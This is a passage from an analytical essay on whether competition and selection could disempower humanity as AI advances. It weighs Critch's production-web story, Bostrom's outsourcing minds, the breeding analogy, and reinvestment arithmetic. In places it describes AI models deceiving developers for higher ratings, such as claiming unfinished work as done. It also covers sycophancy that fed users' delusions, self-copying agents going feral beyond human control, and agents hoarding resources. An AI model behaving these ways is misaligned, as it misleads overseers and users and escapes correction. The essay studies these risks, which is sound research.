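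For most of the scenario, people lose only in relative terms. They control less of the economy but can buy more than before. The loss becomes absolute in the last step, which assumes that production on this scale could exhaust those resources.

In Critch's account, companies drift away from human customers once they no longer need to please people. The main support for this step is a remark about the companies' goals. Each company roughly maximises production in its industry, but its actual objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned on productive business practices. The software has learned how successful firms behave without learning why their owners wanted that success. That would explain why production continues after it stops helping anyone. It also means that the AI systems are not really serving their owners, which is why the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected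 that the story depends on ordinary alignment failures.

A later retelling by Grey and Segerie includes pressure on governments. Some countries pass laws requiring people to oversee major business decisions. Others offer automated companies tax breaks, because these companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. A government that wants to keep people in charge then risks losing the revenue it would use to support them.

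### Why the order of automation may not matter

Critch tells the story several times with different details to illustrate a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to reach the same result even if someone disturbs it, and regardless of which participants carry out each step.

Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It can be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go elsewhere than by persuading that friend to leave the group.

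In version 1b, companies automate engineering before management. The first product is a coding assistant, which firms then use to build negotiating software. In version 1c, banks and governments respond better. Banks automate to handle the faster trade, and regulators demand detailed reports on how companies spend their money and how society gains from it. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. When people ask governments to shut the network down, governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war. Both versions end as 1a does.

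The competitive pressure to produce stays the same. Critch compares it to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. If one firm brings back human managers, its costs rise, rivals take its business, and automation resumes. This suggests two kinds of remedy, and Critch thinks both are needed. Developers can make each AI system care about people, and governments or industries can reduce that pressure. Processes of this kind can also be good, as when private regulators compete to find better ways of making AI safe.

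A fourth version, 1d, takes little more than a year. Automated organisations on the internet start by brokering deals for a new digital currency. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving some homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't campaign for regulation. Later, some of the organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week. In this version the organisations treat people well only while they need public approval.

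Critch's versions of the story make it plausible that the outcome doesn't depend on which jobs are automated first. They are much weaker evidence that the outcome is likely, since Critch wrote the same ending for all of them. None of them varies the details a sceptic would most want to vary, such as whether owners keep collecting dividends or whether the management software keeps consulting the board.

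Another difficulty for the argument is that the competitive pressure driving automation also gives firms a reason to please human customers. Early in the scenario, a firm that doesn't automate fails because buyers prefer its cheaper rivals, and many of those buyers are people. Firms lose this reason to please people only if people no longer account for much of the spending.

Critch still considers the outcome likely. In a discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch puts the chance of extinction from losing control of early advanced AI at about 35%, and adds 50% for "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The total is 85% by 2050. These are personal estimates, not model outputs. Critch attributes the second danger to successionism, the view that AI may rightly take humanity's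 place. Alexander could find no motive for financing a closed loop, but if enough wealthy people held this view, they would have one.

### Bostrom's earlier version

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had already made a similar argument about minds instead of firms. It describes a future in which people have copied their minds into computers. A copy can buy arithmetic from a specialised program more cheaply than it can do sums itself, so it stops doing sums. Then it buys language skills, and eventually it pays a program to make its personal decisions. Copies that prefer to do things themselves are less efficient, so they lose ground to the others. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

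In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work. Humour, love, sport and music have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

The battery company lost its human purposes in a similar way, through a series of efficient replacements. Bostrom also explains why there might be no resources to spare for anything inefficient. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which grows slowly because people take years to raise children and often want few of them. Copied minds could double their numbers in days, faster than the economy could grow, so average income would fall until copies could barely afford to run. Alexander's and Critch's stories don't include this mechanism, which depends on unrestricted copying and on the copies having to share what the economy produces.

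Some behaviour that uses a lot of resources might survive because it demonstrates ability. Only a healthy peacock can bear the handicap of its tail, and writing poetry might similarly prove that a mind has ability to spare. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much of what people value, because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would need fewer resources to verify its ability, much as lenders today check bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their watches.

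Bostrom describes two ways minds that still enjoy life could lose out. They could run out of resources and die out, which is an absolute loss. Or they could survive, perhaps without falling in number, but hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Bostrom calls this a disaster too, because the others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. But Bostrom also accepts that robots without feelings could leave everyone else better off if they added more wealth than they took.

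One might expect minds that value leisure simply to pay for it out of their own money. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect them:

- more powerful competitors might steal their property, or get governments to change the law;
- their values might change over time or fail to pass to their descendants;
- each might want such minds to exist in future but leave it to others to pay.

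Taxes on outsourcing and subsidies for minds that keep their human qualities could alter which minds do best. But a country that adopted them on its own would fall behind countries that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control the process. That conclusion depends on competition leading in this direction, and Bostrom says the paper doesn't claim it will.

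### What would let firms ignore people

In all of these stories, people lose the ability to make firms serve them. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this losing "trade leverage". They consider an economy in which machines do most of the buying and selling bleak but not yet a threat to survival. In their view, the threat comes when automated corporations can maintain and expand the economy without people, who then have nothing to withhold. Losing leverage might leave people unable to stop the corporations, but it doesn't explain why the corporations would turn away customers who can pay.

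*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a clearer reason why automated markets might drift away from human customers. In its scenario, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and keep their earnings. They become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and share prices come to depend on industries in which robots serve robots. Land then earns more from solar panels than from crops, so landowners stop farming and people starve.

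The robots' larger share of spending isn't enough to cause this, because food prices rise as food becomes scarce, and landowners go back to growing it if people can pay. The scenario also requires people to be poor in absolute terms, or too poor to bid against the robots for land. Governments would also have to let the robots own property and vote, which Hendrycks's proposal to withhold legal rights from AI systems for several decades would prevent.

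*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the production web story without robot rights and places the turning point at the moment when the companies can supply one another with everything they need. After that, neither production nor consumption gives them an incentive to protect people. The paper supports this mainly with analogies. Algal blooms live on sunlight and seawater and can poison swimmers without any human involvement. Colonies that once depended on a home country became strong enough to revolt. The fossil fuel industry is hard to regulate even though people built it. In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs from many firms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, though people could reverse the damage.

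The analogies show that a process can harm people without anyone intending it, and that people can lose control of something they started. But none of them is an example of an industry abandoning buyers who still had money. Algae never had customers, and oil companies do a great deal of damage while still selling to people.

An economic model shows why trade between machines need not be a sign of drift. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy that uses no human labour or management and still aims to supply people. Its objective is to maximise

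Σ pᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the amount of good i left over after production has used what it needs, and pᵢ is the price at which people will buy exactly that amount. Goods used only in production count for nothing in this sum. A loop whose steel and robots never turn into anything people buy therefore adds no value, and it lowers the total if it occupies land that could have grown food.

The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich showed that profit-seeking firms can reach this objective without a central planner. His method gives each good used only in production a "shadow price" based on what it contributes to things people buy. If a car sells for $20,000 and everything except the engine costs $15,000, the engine's shadow price is $5,000, and a factory that can't make the engine for $5,000 should close. A plan is optimal, meaning no small change would improve it, if and only if there are shadow prices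 at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Machines could do all the trading in such an economy and still be working for people.

McAllester's model describes an economy at one moment, and the paper leaves open whether automated firms would keep to this objective as technology changed. The model also counts purchases as votes, so a person with no income has no vote. McAllester sets that problem aside, but suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone received the same basic income. Without wages, people would need a payment like this, or shares in the automated firms, to remain customers.

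## The argument that AI is bred by people and so selected for usefulness

People influence which AI systems survive as long as they have money to spend. Customers cancel assistants that disappoint them, companies withdraw models that embarrass them, and engineers decide which version to train further. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that this makes AI systems more like dogs than wolves. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. But selection tends to produce selfish creatures in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, whereas breeding produces whatever traits the breeder rewards. Developers and their customers mostly reward usefulness.

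### Degrees of Darwinism

The argument starts from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, whose dimensions measure how closely a process resembles textbook evolution. They include how accurately parents pass on their traits, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Some processes only just qualify as Darwinian. Empires compete and some outgrow others, but they don't have offspring in any clear sense, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

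Boudry and Friederich place AI development a long way from the textbook case.

| Dimension | Typical wild species | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many lineages, including competitors' |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Often an engineer's deliberate choice |
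| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating | Developers, customers and regulators |

Redesign and borrowing weaken selection, because they can change all the models in a market without eliminating any of them. But this matters little to whether AI systems become selfish, since bacteria constantly borrow genes from each other and still evolve into dangerous strains. The argument depends mostly on who does the selecting.

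Dogs are the main example. Owners kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so most breeds are friendly. This counts as natural selection under Lewontin's definition, and Hendrycks agrees that it does. But the evidence that natural selection produces selfish animals comes from the wild. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses the broad definition to show that AI is under selection, and then a narrow one to predict what it will be like.

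Breeding can change temperament quickly. In the 1950s the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding from the friendliest silver foxes. The Scientist reports that within ten generations the foxes sought out people and licked their hands. Critics have since disputed another claim drawn from the experiment, that physical changes such as floppy ears come with tameness.

AI developers can go further than fox breeders, because they can retrain a model they don't like. Boudry notes in an online summary of *The Selfish Machine* that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave a spouse, its developer hurries to fix it. Rival governments have a similar interest, since even a state that wants killer robots doesn't want them to kill their makers.

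Boudry and Friederich claim only that AI systems won't become selfish by default, not that a domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill, with every copy under human control.

They also consider an AI system clever enough to work out what its breeders want and hide its real motives. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so selection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it wouldn't apply if an AI system got its motives another way, such as by instrumental convergence, which the paper sets aside.

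### Selected to please

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) also argues that language models have no drive to acquire resources. An organism has to keep taking in food and repairing itself, or it dies. Animals had to compete for resources, so evolution gave them a drive to acquire as much as possible and keep rivals away. A language model instead gets its goals from the user's prompt. Technicians keep its data centre running, and if the power failed, the model would just stop.

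Heylighen argues that users select for usefulness. Training on human feedback is a faster version of the same process, since it strengthens responses that people like and weakens the others. The likely fault is therefore sycophancy, where the system flatters users and agrees with them too readily. This can do serious harm, and Heylighen cites reports of people who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged their delusions.

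Sycophancy also suggests that people breed AI imperfectly. Few people want an assistant that confirms their mistakes, but when comparing two answers, many prefer the one that agrees with them. Darwin remarked that breeders can act only on external and visible traits. If agreement is easier to see than accuracy, people will end up selecting for agreement.

An AI agent can be useful to one person and also gather resources. For an investor, the most useful agent may be the one that acquires the most property. Heylighen's account of where drives come from suggests that AI systems could acquire something like drives if they had to earn the resources they need to keep running. Thrifty agents could spread through Pilgrim and colleagues' market even without a drive to survive.

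Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no agent could calculate every way of pursuing a goal. Chess alone, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows about 4 × 10^88 sequences. In Heylighen's view, an intelligent system therefore needs values to determine what is worth considering, and language models absorb theirs from human writing. But chess programs beat every grandmaster by using shortcuts instead of examining all those sequences. A system can evidently pursue a narrow goal very well this way, so the size of the search doesn't rule out an AI system that finds money useful for whatever it is trying to do.

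### The exchange in PNAS

In their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues criticised the comparison of AI with domestic animals. In *Domesticated, not feral*, a July letter to the same journal, Boudry replied that they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the same case at greater length.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model write a new version of it. Müller and colleagues thought techniques like this were moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of having offspring depends mainly on two coding tests that people chose. So people still decide what counts as success, even though the agents write their own variations.

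Müller and colleagues also object that nobody oversees the breeding of open models. Even if a laboratory selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that animals and crops never had a central breeder either. Medieval farmers developed their varieties through countless separate decisions, and having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that every lineage turns selfish. An engaging but harmful AI product would be like a cigarette, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive for profit.

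The comparison with tobacco supports Boudry's point about where the harm comes from, but it isn't reassuring, because cigarettes killed a great many people while humans approved every stage of production. The point about diversity also has a limit, because breeders with different tastes can still face the same pressures. In Laufer and colleagues' family tree of models, thousands of independent developers changed their models in the same direction.

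The two sides disagree most sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues, in their July reply, argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain further abilities, including copying themselves with variations. Boudry thinks much of the apparent deception is storytelling. He argues that a model trained on human writing will play a scheming machine if the situation calls for one, just as it will declare its love in a romance. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, similarly explains apparent self-preservation as imitation of human behaviour in the training data.

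Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, which says that laboratories retrain deceptive models and select against them. If so, deception affects which models have successors. It lowers a model's chances when developers notice it, but may raise them when they don't, for example if a model gets higher ratings by claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Models could first acquire the behaviour through imitation, and selection could then preserve it.

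Boudry concedes that AI breeders increasingly have to judge systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work, though the same was true of dog breeders for millennia. He also thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or malice, and would then be very hard to eradicate. Müller and colleagues, on the other side, concede that the AI systems that copied themselves in experiments had not evolved the ability, and that evolvable AI may still be in its early stages.

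Timing and severity remain open questions. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, which they usually need alive. But AI systems that could do without people would be more like competing species, and Boudry's earlier essay mentions the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction.

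He also objects to the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues invoke, because caution can also cause harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, for example, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI systems that copy themselves. The objection applies less to this ban, because people could still use AI in other ways.

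### What breeders get without wanting it

Hens are a harder test of the analogy than dogs. Over more than 20 years, breeders selected a commercial line of hens for egg production, and the hens laid more eggs. Deaths from pecking and cannibalism among hens with untrimmed beaks also rose about tenfold (*The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*), which no breeder wanted. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, because they injure the others. Breeding from the best individual layers can therefore reduce the total number of eggs.

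The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose ten agents share a set of servers and each completes ten jobs a day. One variant reserves more memory than it needs, which lets it complete two extra jobs but makes each of the others complete one fewer, so total output falls from 100 to 93. The operator sees one agent completing 12 jobs and the others completing 9 each, and copies the best one. When all ten agents reserve extra memory, each completes only three jobs, for a total of 30. Although a person chose every copy for its high output, the resulting agents take more resources than they need and complete fewer jobs than the original ten.

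Hens don't always turn out this way. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes studies in which selecting poultry for body weight or efficient use of feed went with less aggression, and others in which selecting for egg production led to more. Breeders can also correct the problem by changing what they measure. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that hens bred for their effects on group mates were less fearful and had fewer comb and toe injuries. Likewise, an operator who measured the output of the whole server room would stop copying the hoarder.

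Human selection doesn't guarantee the traits people want, even when they keep full control over breeding. The outcome depends on what they measure, and competition affects that too.

### Breeders who compete

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can make a dangerous technology safer. Airlines advertise their safety records because passengers want to fly safely. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, partly because of strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand it less well. But they see no reason why either difference should favour selfish AI.

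Airline passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, but competition for customers works less well when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose two companies sell purchasing agents to factories. One agent buys only the server capacity the factory needs. The other also buys spare capacity and resells it when prices rise, which makes money for the factory but raises costs for hospitals and schools that rent servers. The factory owner will probably choose the second agent. Its maker then sells more copies, and a competitor that refuses to offer the feature loses business.

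The agents in this example do exactly what their buyers want, and that is enough for selection to favour resource-seeking, without anyone losing control of an AI system. Open Forum makes a related qualification when it says tamed AI serves humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine". The breeding argument is strong against the idea that AI systems will come to pursue their own interests by default, but it gives much less reason to think that people who don't own or buy them will be better off.

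### Domesticated species that went feral

Domestic animals and plants escape fairly often. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) lists dogs, pigs, horses, pigeons and several crops among the species that have gone feral. Rice has gone feral more than once, in Asia and in North America, and now grows as a weed. Of the 25 most important domesticated plants, 23 have passed genes to wild populations.

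Escaped populations can evolve quickly, but they don't simply turn back into their wild ancestors. Domestication leaves some animals and plants poorly suited to life on their own. Gering and colleagues suspect that in other cases, traits farmers selected for, such as fast growth and high fertility, help a feral population get established. Similarly, its training to obey might handicap an escaped AI system, while its ability to write software and find cheap servers might help it.

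Domestication isn't always a matter of human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than is usually assumed. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* explains that Darwin thought natural selection inevitably continued in environments people had made. Breeding and open competition can likewise operate on the same population of AI agents. A company might choose its agents by their test scores but also keep some old ones because nobody remembers how to remove them.

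### How to tell when people have stopped breeding AI

Rana and Singh suggest asking whether an AI system can become a lineage. They mention Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. This produces lasting variation, but a lineage also requires copying, and people usually decide whether to start another copy.

A system that covered its own costs could take that decision away from people. Suppose an agent earns $12 a day from online work and pays $10 for its server. If its owner collects the other $2 and decides whether to start a second agent, people are still breeding it. If the agent keeps the money and spends $200 on a copy of itself whenever it can afford one, its numbers double every 100 days, and one agent becomes about a thousand in 1,000 days. A variant that earns $13 a day doubles about every 67 days and has about 32 times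 as many copies by then, even if nobody has compared the two.

An agent could gain an extra dollar from better work, a cheaper server or fraud. Open competition might therefore still favour useful agents, as long as honest work for customers was the best source of income. But people could no longer stop an undesirable variant just by declining to copy it.

Several observations together would show that this change had happened:

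- AI systems are running that no person or company ordered or pays for;
- they make further copies, which inherit differences between them;
- over several generations, the versions that earn more or are harder to delete become more common;
- the population recovers after operators try to shut it down.

Changing what people reward would be a more direct test of whether they are selecting the systems. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding tests were replaced with different ones, different agents would have offspring. If people change what they reward and the mix of running systems stays the same, something else is selecting them.

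An AI agent with no owner could pass for somebody's ordinary software, so it might take a while to discover. Przewalski's horse similarly passed for a truly wild species until ancient DNA showed, as Gering and colleagues report, that it descends from horses domesticated by the Botai culture. Rana and Singh propose that developers sign each variant of a high-impact agent and keep the power to revoke it. Signing would give investigators a way to spot an agent that nobody had authorised.

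## The argument that human values cost too little for competition to remove them

The comparison with dog breeding depends on people deciding which AI systems to copy. Another objection applies even if open competition determines who grows, and favours whoever puts the most into further growth. An investor who hopes to build hospitals in a hundred years has the same reason to reinvest today as one who only wants a bigger factory. Competition would then favour saving, which people who care about each other can also do.

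Paul Christiano made this objection in 2021, in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the post in which Critch told the production web story. He accepted that automated firms would produce and invest as much as they could, but saw no reason why firms that really worked for their shareholders would stop paying them the proceeds. In his view, keeping people safe and comfortable would take so little of a fast-growing economy that anyone who refused to pay for it would gain very little.

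### Growing first and spending later

The researcher Carl Shulman had already made an extreme version of the argument. He imagined two civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. The Eudaimonians can keep the Locusts from capturing almost everything by delaying construction. They can spread at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can get to, and start building then.

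Until that point, the Eudaimonians' only handicap is that their probes carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end. Each probe already needs engines, fuel, shielding and a huge amount of data, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

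If the probes could spread forever, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of space puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the probes eventually run out of new territory. Copying errors could also delete the instruction, but Shulman thinks this is much less of a problem for computers than for animals, because computers can compare several copies and correct the mistakes.

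Shulman's argument depends on both patience and secure property. Robin Hanson replied that the strategy works if a civilisation is patient enough to first compete as hard as everyone else, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader objected that the Eudaimonians also have to be able to defend what they capture. If attackers can easily take a star system from owners who devote any resources to happiness, the owners may have to use them all for weapons.

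### What a lower reinvestment rate costs

People alive today can't postpone eating until the economy stops growing, so they have to reinvest somewhat less than a firm that spends nothing on them. In Christiano's example, if the average reinvestment rate is 99% and one person's is 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The result depends slightly on how wealth grows. Suppose everyone earns the same return r, the average investor puts a fraction S of that income into further growth, and one saver puts in a fraction s. Average wealth then grows at the rate rS and the saver's at the rate rs. By the time the economy has grown by a factor G, the saver's wealth has grown by G^(s/S), so the saver keeps this fraction of the original share:

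G^(s/S − 1)

By this calculation, someone who saves 95% while others save 99% keeps 0.69 of their original share after the economy grows 10,000-fold. Christiano's "about half" is closer to the result if wealth doubles each period and people then spend out of the total. The economy then takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold, and the 95% saver's share shrinks by a factor of 0.95/0.99 in each, which leaves 0.57 of the original share.

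| Saver reinvests | Others reinvest | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in the saver's own wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 69% | About 6,900-fold |
| 95%, wealth doubling before spending | 99% | 57% | About 5,700-fold |
| 80% | 100% | 16% | About 1,600-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 25% | 100% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

All of these savers end up richer but with a smaller share of total wealth. Even the last one, who has lost 99.9% of the original share, is ten times as rich as before.

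The dispute depends on how large a gap between savings rates is realistic. Christiano listed possible advantages of ignoring human values, though he doubted that any of them was Critch's view. One was that power-seeking firms would reinvest close to 100%, compared with a world savings rate that he put at about 25%. With those rates, the lower saver's share halves by the time the economy has grown 2.5-fold. If the rates are instead 95% and 99%, the share doesn't halve until the economy has grown about 28 million-fold.

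These figures assume that everyone else already reinvests at the higher rate. If the high savers start with only 1% of all wealth, and everyone else reinvests 25%, the high savers own half of all wealth once the others' wealth has grown 4.6-fold. If the high savers instead reinvest 99% and everyone else reinvests 95%, the others' wealth would have to grow about 10^47-fold before the high savers owned half.

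In a much richer economy, though, people could save a much larger fraction of their income than they do today. Someone with $1 million and a 10% return, who spends $75,000 a year, is reinvesting 25% of their income. If their income reached $10 million and they still spent $75,000, they would be reinvesting more than 99%. In effect, $750,000 of the original million pays for their living costs forever and the other $250,000 grows at the full rate. Their share of total wealth falls to a quarter of its original size and then stays there. For someone who starts with $100 million, the same spending reduces their share by less than 1%.

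Competition is much less of a threat if spending on people is a fixed amount than if it has to grow as fast as the economy. Spending might have to grow that fast if keeping the planet habitable became very expensive, which Christiano considered implausible. The argument is also little reassurance to people who own nothing, since they have no share to reinvest.

### Which investors survive

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley study the same problem in theoretical markets. They ask which investors still have anything to consume in the very long run. They assume complete markets, in which people can insure against any event or bet on it. Survival then depends only on investors' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs.

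*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a simple version of the rule for a world in which chance events follow fixed odds. Each investor has a survival index:

log β − I

Here β is the discount factor, or how much the investor values consumption next period compared with consumption now. The term I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true odds, and is zero if they are right. An investor with a lower index than someone else eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

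An investor who gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of consumption will reinvest a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount factor every period. If two such investors have accurate beliefs and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the second one's wealth falls by about 4% relative to the first's each period and halves about every 17 periods. This is Christiano's example, except that the economy here doesn't grow, so the second investor's wealth shrinks in absolute terms. Critch could point out that any lasting gap, however small, eventually drives the second investor's share of wealth toward zero, though Christiano could respond that the gap is in patience, and that a patient philanthropist outlasts an impatient industrialist.

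Patience and good forecasting can partly substitute for each other. Suppose the more patient investor thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. Their index is about −0.030, still better than the −0.051 of the less patient investor who knows the true odds. If the more patient investor instead thinks the chance is 70%, their index drops to −0.097 and they lose. A difference of a few points in saving therefore matters about as much as a moderate forecasting error, and people whose AI advisers predict badly could lose out even if they save as much as anyone.

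Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found something similar for firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Which firms survive depends on their returns and their owners' patience, not on what the owners like to consume. Owners who are driven out chose to spend early, which was their best plan given how little they cared about the future. A group that wants to last can choose to spend less early on.

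These results assume an economy of limited size, whereas Christiano's argument concerns one that grows 10,000-fold, which affects how far they support him. Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) explains that investors' tastes do matter in a growing economy, because growth favours people whose appetite for more consumption fades slowly as they consume more.

For example, suppose the economy grows by 5% a period. One investor has a discount factor of 0.96 and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of consumption. Another has a discount factor of 0.95 but has to quadruple consumption to double their satisfaction, so extra consumption loses its value to them more slowly. Growth raises the second investor's index from −0.051 to about −0.027, while the first investor's stays at −0.041, so the less patient investor ends up with nearly everything. An investor who wants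 everyone housed and fed has less use for more wealth once they are, while one who wants as many factories as possible can always use more. Growth might therefore select against some human values, even among equally patient investors, though not against a wish to create as many happy lives as possible.

The results also rely on the strong assumption that markets are complete, meaning investors can trade against every risk. Blume and Easley show that the results can fail when markets are incomplete. If overly optimistic investors bid up the price of assets, sensible investors may spend more now and save less. This is reasonable for each of them, but they can end up losing everything to the optimists.

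### Copying a rival's strategy

Saving is only one way of gaining influence. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, proposes more generally that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power that its owners can later use for whatever they want. If people and their AI systems start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

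The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

Economies are more complicated than noughts and crosses, and Christiano presented the assumption as one that could fail in particular ways. In the comments on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't. An AI system that respects its user's wishes would go along with those mistakes, while an unaligned one could exploit them. Christiano answered that the user could ask for something less specific than "start a car company", such as making money and leaving the user in control of it. A system with that goal could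 use everything that unaligned AI systems know about which resources are valuable.

They also disagreed about how much it matters that some people care little about the distant future. Christiano expected this to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, after which the two sides would compete on equal terms. Wei Dai thought even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano partly shared this worry, and was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

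The assumption is more plausible when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A later critic gave an example of what can go wrong in other cases. Player A values winning at 3, a win for player B at 2 and a double loss at 0, so A would rather see B win than have both lose. B values winning at 3 and anything else at 0.

In a game between two players, A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2 and a loss for both at 0, while B cares only about winning. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice, with the button now giving B the 60% chance. If both pass, a coin toss decides the winner. B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. A therefore expects 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. B wins without taking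 any risk because A would rather B win than both lose. People who don't want to wreck the world could be at the same disadvantage against an AI system that doesn't care.

Competition can also waste resources without changing anyone's share. Suppose two players each own half of one galaxy and spend part of it on a race for a second, which they divide in proportion to what each has spent. If a player spends c and the rival spends d, the player ends up with 0.5 − c + c / (c + d). In equilibrium, each spends 0.25, half of what they own. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, instead of the 1.0 they would have had by agreeing to split it without a race. Shulman's Eudaimonians could likewise keep their share of the universe and still waste much of it. The amount wasted depends on how much speed extra spending adds, which the participants in that later discussion disagreed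 about.

### The exchange between Critch and Christiano

Critch replied in 2021 that entities that plan to use their resources only to acquire more tend to beat entities that also want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano asked where the advantage came from, since reinvesting a few percentage points more would produce it only very slowly.

Critch answered with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture emerges that puts efficient business first. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on limits. The subculture makes A more productive, A begins to dominate or threaten B, and B lets a similar subculture grow in order to keep up. Each advantage is small, but Critch thought they would add up. The AI systems in this story do what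 the subcultures want, but power passes to people who don't much care whether humanity survives.

Christiano still wanted to know why B couldn't keep its values and invest just as hard. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture's methods or invest in its companies. This would fill the world with similar operations, which could cooperate because they shared a goal. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage by then, but asked what had made it worth copying in the first place.

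Copying also isn't necessarily a defeat for human values. If a pension fund buys shares in a ruthless automated firm that pays dividends, the fund's pensioners benefit from the ruthlessness. They lose control only if the firm stops answering to its shareholders, or if running the fund gradually changes what the fund's managers want. Critch's story relies on the second possibility, which the reinvestment arithmetic leaves out because it treats everyone's values as fixed.

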